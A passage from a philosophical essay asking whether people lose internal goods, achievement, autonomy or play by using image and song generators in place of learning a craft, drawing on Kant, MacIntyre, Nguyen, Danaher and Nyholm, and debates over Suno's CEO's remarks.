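Kant's reason for the duty also looks weaker than it did in 1785. If talents matter because they are useful, and software can supply a picture whenever someone needs one, a talent for drawing matters less. The translator of this edition argues in a note that Kant's universal-law test can only rule out particular plans and can't produce a positive duty to develop talents. He suggests a better basis that Kant used later, the value of humanity in one's own person, which does not depend on whether anyone needs a drawing.

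Generative AI complicates the freedom to choose which skills to learn. The nurse can justify not learning to draw because she is learning something else. But the chatbot that draws for her can also write her Portuguese, plan her lessons and summarise the novels she meant to read. Someone who gives up each of these in turn, always using the others as the excuse, ends up much like Kant's idle man, who neglects his talents.

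### What only players of the game can get

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but loves sweets. He offers the child sweets for playing, and more if she wins. As long as she cares only about the sweets, she has no reason not to cheat. MacIntyre hopes that she will eventually find other reasons to play in the analysis, imagination and competitive intensity that chess demands, after which she would be cheating only herself if she broke the rules.

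Sweets, money and fame are external goods, because people can get them in many other ways. The internal goods of chess are available only through chess or something very like it. MacIntyre also applies this distinction to portrait painting, where the internal goods include excellent portraits and the life of someone trying to paint them. People share in internal goods by accepting the standards of a practice and trying to meet them.

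The case against skipping the craft rests on two premises, that painting has internal goods and that people who generate pictures don't obtain them. The first is hard to deny. A portraitist who finally makes a jaw look three-dimensional enjoys something that money couldn't buy her. The second is probably true of someone who types a request and prints the result, because she gets only a portrait, as the child gets only sweets.

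A defender of AI can answer that generating pictures may have internal goods of its own. The designer who put an empty chair under a spotlight for her jazz poster was also trying to meet a standard. MacIntyre holds that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods. If this disqualifies a beginner from deciding that painting has nothing to offer, it also disqualifies a painter who has never worked seriously with a generator from dismissing what the designer got out of using one.

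Even if painting offers far more, it is one practice among thousands, and everyone who takes it up forgoes the internal goods of others, such as sailing or amateur astronomy. MacIntyre's argument gives beginners a good reason to try painting properly before they decide against it, but much less reason to think they must continue.

### Difficulty and achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result, and holds that the difficulty adds to its value. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, build on her account to ask what automation does to paid work. They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far it comes from the person's own actions rather than luck, how much the person committed to it, and how freely they did so.

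Danaher and Nyholm think automation tends to undermine achievement by moving people to less valuable tasks, weakening the link between what they do and the result, and reducing the time and effort the result takes. Someone who types "lighthouse in a storm" and receives a magnificent picture has acted freely, and the picture may be valuable. But it took her seconds, and she decided almost nothing in it. She is more like Danaher and Nyholm's lottery winner, who bought the ticket but hardly achieved his wealth, than like a painter.

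Danaher and Nyholm make an exception for people who direct machines. Engineers who design a car still play a significant part in the result when a factory builds it. An illustrator who gives the software a detailed sketch is in a similar position. But Danaher and Nyholm doubt that direction counts for as much when the machine works in ways its directors can't foresee. The programmers of AlphaGo built and supervised it, but its winning moves surprised them, so those moves were not really theirs. A generated picture can surprise the person who requested it in the same way.

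Difficulty supports this argument less than it seems to. Danaher and Nyholm accept that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can be an achievement in itself. If Mozart composed an opera with less effort than a weaker composer needed, his opera might still be as great an achievement. So critics of AI have to show that the difficulty of painting has a purpose, not just that painting takes longer. The difficulty has no purpose for a café owner who needs a sign, but for someone who wants to be able to paint, overcoming it is part of what she wants to do.

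The effort may also move elsewhere. A woman who could never have drawn 100,000 frames might spend two years making an animated film with AI, struggling with its story and timing. Danaher and Nyholm consider a similar reply about Uber drivers, who no longer have to find passengers but drive longer hours. They answer that extra effort on a less valuable task doesn't make up for the loss. But her film may be more valuable than anything she would have drawn.

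Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds an ambiguity in the thesis that also matters for artistic skill. Automation might create some gaps where people used to achieve things, or it might leave them with fewer possibilities for achievement on balance. A city could have far fewer competent portraitists and far more people who have finished a film. The decline in portraitists would establish a gap, but anyone claiming an overall loss would have to weigh it against the increase in people finishing films.

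### Taking a taxi to the finish line

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen argues that people want to judge art for themselves because trying to reach correct judgements is a valuable activity. If they only wanted correct judgements, they would save time by asking an expert. In his comparison, a marathon runner could reach the finish much faster by taxi, but that would defeat the point. People still aim at correct judgements, just as players of a board game try to win although they mostly care about playing.

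Nguyen imagines a man called Brandon, who visits museums only with an audio guide. Brandon looks where the guide tells him to, finds each detail it mentions, and accepts its verdict once he can see why. His opinions are reliable, but he never chooses what to look at or forms a view of his own. Nguyen sees no harm in starting out this way, but he thinks Brandon's aesthetic life is much poorer than that of a film fan who thinks hard about everything she watches and is sometimes wrong.

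Nguyen's account applies directly to someone who asks a chatbot what to think of every painting. Applying it to people who generate paintings takes an extra step, because he limits it to appreciating art. For example, he accepts that art historians may defer to experts, since they want the facts.

In the New Yorker's *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Ted Chiang describes art as the result of many choices. A ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, he says, while a person writing a prompt makes very few. If each choice involves judging what the work needs, a writer does a great deal of what Nguyen values, and someone who prompts for a story skips most of it. The illustrator Christoph Niemann, whom Willison (2025) quotes, similarly says that new ideas come to him when he gets lost, so he can't make art if he is "excluded from the most crucial moments".

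Nguyen's discussion of rock climbing explains why the method matters. Climbers usually carry a rope for safety but don't let themselves pull on it. This rule, which novices find arbitrary, makes climbers study each rock face and invent a way up it, whereas pulling on the rope would involve much the same movements on every cliff. Similarly, a person can ask an AI for pictures of a fox, a lighthouse and a sleeping child in almost the same way, but has to solve different problems to draw them.

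But nobody has to take up climbing, and a tourist who rides a cable car to the summit isn't cheating. *Art as a Shelter from Science*, a later work by Nguyen, describes the rules of aesthetic appreciation as ones that people have set to shape an activity they cherish. If making art is like this too, people can set other rules for it. Wanting to draw is a good reason not to let software do the drawing, but someone who just wants a picture of a fox has no such reason.

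### Do people enjoy making music?

The four arguments assume that the process is worth going through. Mikey Shulman, chief executive of the AI song-generation company Suno, appeared to deny this in January 2025, when he said on a podcast that most people "don't enjoy the majority of the time they spend making music". Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks, skill doesn’t matter* (2025) reports that he presented the practice needed to master an instrument or production software as a barrier for most people. He wanted a music industry with many more participants, and expected taste to matter more in future and skill much less.

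Musicians objected, and Shulman soon admitted that he had expressed himself badly, according to Mixmag's *CEO of AI music app Suno criticised*. A year later he told the Associated Press that he wished he had "said different words". In that interview, which WBUR carried as *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), he explains that perfecting music takes many repetitions, not all of them enjoyable. He took up the bass at twelve and played in rock bands, which gave him some of the best moments of his life.

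Ge Wang (2025), who teaches music and computer science at Stanford, concedes much of the original remark in *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable*. He agrees that musicians spend far more time in practice rooms than on stage, and that hikers put up with blisters and mosquitoes. But he argues that people choose these challenges because they are often what makes an activity fulfilling. He compares Suno to a company that tells mountaineers climbing is unpleasant and then sells them helicopter tickets.

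Shulman and Wang can therefore both be right. Adding up enjoyable and unenjoyable hours can't show whether an activity was worth doing. A guitarist might dislike six of every ten hours she plays and still be glad she played all ten, if the other four are good enough or if she values what she is becoming. Shulman's own years in bands seem to fit this pattern.

But Wang's examples, like Ira Glass's, are people who kept going. People who were glad to give up the piano may lose little besides scale practice when they use a song generator.

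Nir Eisikovits and Alec Stubbs, philosophers at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argue in an essay republished by Academic Matters that people who skip the craft lose a form of play. They deny that artists can separate having an idea from carrying it out, since novelists rewrite their chapters and comedians adjust their jokes to the laughs and groans. Carrying out an idea can also absorb artists so fully that they lose track of time and forget their worries, a state known as flow. Eisikovits and Stubbs think this kind of play needs no further purpose, but that it depends on skill and practice, which ChatGPT and image generators are meant to make unnecessary.

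This is a different good from the one Wang describes. A pianist who repeats one awkward bar for an hour is probably not in flow, though the practice may let her become absorbed in the piece next month. A person who skips the practice might miss the absorption, the satisfaction of having overcome something, or both.

The argument from play has a weakness, because people can also become absorbed in generating things. Eisikovits and Stubbs themselves mention an AI picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair after its maker spent about 80 hours adjusting the description. USV, a venture capital firm with a stake in Suno, writes that people use the software "for the simple joy of creating music". The firm has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is probably true of some users. If play needs no outside justification, neither does theirs. Critics could reply that play with so little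 resistance soon becomes dull, and it would be worth testing this by asking the same people again after a year.

None of these critics wants to forbid the software. Eisikovits and Stubbs do not object to a game designer asking the software for pictures of a Renaissance town for inspiration, as long as artists do most of the work themselves. Wang says of AI art that "there should be room for that, too", and wants the same room for people who labour at their art without enjoying every minute.

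### Audiences, and arts nobody has time for

Sanderson holds that art matters most for how it changes the person who makes it. Several people disagreed in *Brandon Sanderson*, a discussion of his talk on a forum for writers. One thought art's main purpose was to communicate with an audience and move it. A man in hospital who laughs at a generated story is better off for an hour, whether or not its author learned anything by making it.

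Caring about audiences doesn't always favour AI, though. In *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, Newport sees art as transmitting a complex state of mind from the artist to the audience, so he finds the idea of reading a language model's book absurd. Eisikovits and Stubbs add that audiences value knowing that human effort went into a work. They recall a scene in the film *Gattaca* in which a pianist finishes a haunting piece and turns out to have twelve fingers, and they wonder whether the discovery takes away some of the awe.

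These points are stronger for a love poem than for music to cook by. They also give little support to the idea that most people should learn a craft, since readers who want novels by human beings need only some people to write them.

Nobody can learn every art. One member of the forum has a friend who designs scenes and characters for big films and strongly opposes using AI for that work. The friend, who has no training in music, tried Suno and was thrilled. These reactions may be inconsistent if the friend's objection concerns jobs or copyright, but they are consistent as a view about learning, because someone who has spent years on one demanding craft has used the freedom Kant allows in choosing which talents to develop.

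Another member would not use AI for writing or photography, which they could already do, but had used it to make an oil painting for a book cover. They worried that they objected to AI only where they had some ability. They also suspected that they couldn't see how bad the painting was, and decided not to use it. People may see the value of the crafts they know and the convenience of skipping the others, which is a reason to put less weight on the confidence of both painters and software enthusiasts.

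### What the person would otherwise have done

According to MusicRadar's *We're the Ozempic of the music industry*, Shulman told an interviewer that he loves a funny song he made with his four-year-old, though he accepts that other people would call it slop. Many parents now make birthday songs like this. Most of them would otherwise have sung the usual one or bought a card, so they give up no training.

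If a father who writes his daughter a clumsy verse every year and accompanies it on the guitar generates the song instead, he loses only an evening's practice, but the song may mean less as a gift. *Losing Our Voice?* (Robbins and Blundell, 2025) discusses apologies, whose value depends partly on the effort behind them. It also notes that people who use AI still make some effort, and that it's hard to say how much less effort would be wrong. If the daughter is four, she may care mainly that the song has her name in it and that her father made it with her.

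Jonathan Wyner, who teaches music production at Berklee College of Music in Boston, told the Associated Press that AI makes some kinds of music-making possible for the first time and makes music-making more accessible. Similarly, a man whose hands shake too much to hold a pencil, and who would otherwise make no pictures, gains a means of expression from an image generator and loses no skill. It would be perverse to tell him that the difficulty is good for him, because he didn't choose it and struggling with an unsuitable tool would teach him very little about pictures.

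But disabled people have different abilities and ambitions. Some paint with a brush held in the mouth and become very skilled. A beginner who would have learned to do this could lose as much as anyone else by relying on a generator, and it would be patronising to assume otherwise. The kind of tool also matters. Software that chooses the pose, the light and the colours gives the man a picture, but the picture may express little of what he had in mind. With software that let him place each line by moving his eyes, he would make those decisions himself and could get better at making them.

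The test is easy to apply to a parent who has one birthday to prepare for and doesn't own an instrument. It is harder to apply to a fifteen-year-old who says she was never going to learn to draw. She can't really know that, and having a generator may make her prediction come true.

### Worse, wrong, or other people's business

Someone who thinks a choice regrettable may mean that it is worse for the person who makes it, that it is morally wrong, or that other people are entitled to prevent it. Often one of these claims is true and another is false. A man who gives up the cello to watch television may have a worse life without wronging anyone. A man who breaks a promise to visit a friend does wrong, but nobody is entitled to force him to go.

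Kant's *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* gives a further reason to keep the last two apart. Kant argues that others can force me to do something, but they can't force me to make it my own aim. Duties such as developing one's talents require a person to have a certain aim, so they rest on self-constraint. If a government fined adults who didn't practise an instrument, more of them might practise, but the fines couldn't make them adopt self-improvement as their aim.

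The woman who would have become a decent painter may well be worse off for her choice, depending on what she does with the time and how much she would have enjoyed painting. It is hard to see the choice as wrong if she develops other abilities. But Robbins and Blundell argue that widespread use of AI makes people distrust, devalue and give up on human expression, even people who avoid the software. If so, her choice affects others. Still, AI pictures she keeps on her own wall contribute almost nothing to this, unlike pictures she sells as hand-painted, which would also deceive the buyers.

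Her friends may still try to persuade her to take a class. John Stuart Mill thought an adult's own good was a reason to argue with her but not to compel her. Her friends might also see some charm in what she does. The artist Angie Wang told Nautilus that artists feel violated by the use of their work to train AI, but she also finds a lot of people's image-making "very sweet".

An art student who hands in a generated figure for a life-drawing class chooses badly by her own standards, since she enrolled to learn to draw. If the class forbids it, she also deceives her teacher and is unfair to classmates who drew their own. The school may stop her because she accepted its rules and is free to leave, but its authority depends on what the course is for. A ban makes sense in life drawing, but a film editing course has little reason to require students to draw their own storyboards.

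The school has duties in return. It should explain what a difficult exercise is meant to teach, because hardship has no value in itself. It shouldn't certify that a student can draw if it has never watched her do so. And if it forbids generators, it shouldn't also cut the hours for drawing, because students would lose the substitute without getting enough time to learn the craft. Many design schools cut those hours when they adopted CAD.

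A child has much less freedom to skip the craft. Mill exempted children from his principle, since they can't yet judge what they are giving up, and the adults they become will bear the loss without having had a say. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off important options before a child is old enough to choose. A teacher may require a nine-year-old to draw some horses, even though the girl does nothing wrong by generating the ones in her comic, just as the adult in MacIntyre's example may give a child sweets for playing chess until she discovers why people like it.

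But a child can't keep every future open, because an hour spent on violin can't be spent on football. The argument supports a fair trial of several arts, perhaps the modest amount of early practice that Aristotle recommended, but not years of compulsory training in one. Kant's point about aims also applies. Adults can make a child practise, but if she still hates it after a fair trial, more compulsion is unlikely to make her care about music. Teaching a lesson without generators also doesn't require banning them at home.

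A company that advertises art without practice makes a choice that affects other people's learning. Suno's investors and executives promote the idea energetically. One podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital is titled *Suno's Mikey Shulman: Everyone Can Make Music Now*. Whether customers are worse off depends on who they are. A parent preparing for a birthday gains a song, but a teenager who would have learned the guitar may lose a good deal.

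Selling a shortcut is not wrong in itself. A bakery has no duty to teach its customers to bake, but it also doesn't tell them that buying bread makes them bakers. The promise that everyone can make music is true in the sense that anyone can obtain a new song, but it misleads a fifteen-year-old who takes it to mean that she is becoming a musician. Wang suspects that companies like Suno have an interest in this confusion, because they profit by turning people who might have made things into consumers while calling them creators.

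The number of people who skip the craft also matters. Kant leaves one person free to neglect the guitar, since she can develop another talent instead. Shulman has said that to change how a billion people experience music, you have to build something for a billion people. A company with that ambition can't assume that none of its customers would otherwise have learned the craft, and it has more reason than any hobbyist to find out how many of them stop practising.

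Governments may reasonably act against false claims about learning and be stricter about marketing to children. Protecting adults' development by stopping them from using song generators would be much harder to justify, because that development is their own concern and experiments have not shown that the software generally harms it. A company that sells its software to schools as a way to learn music should have to show that pupils who use it get better at playing, singing or composing without it.
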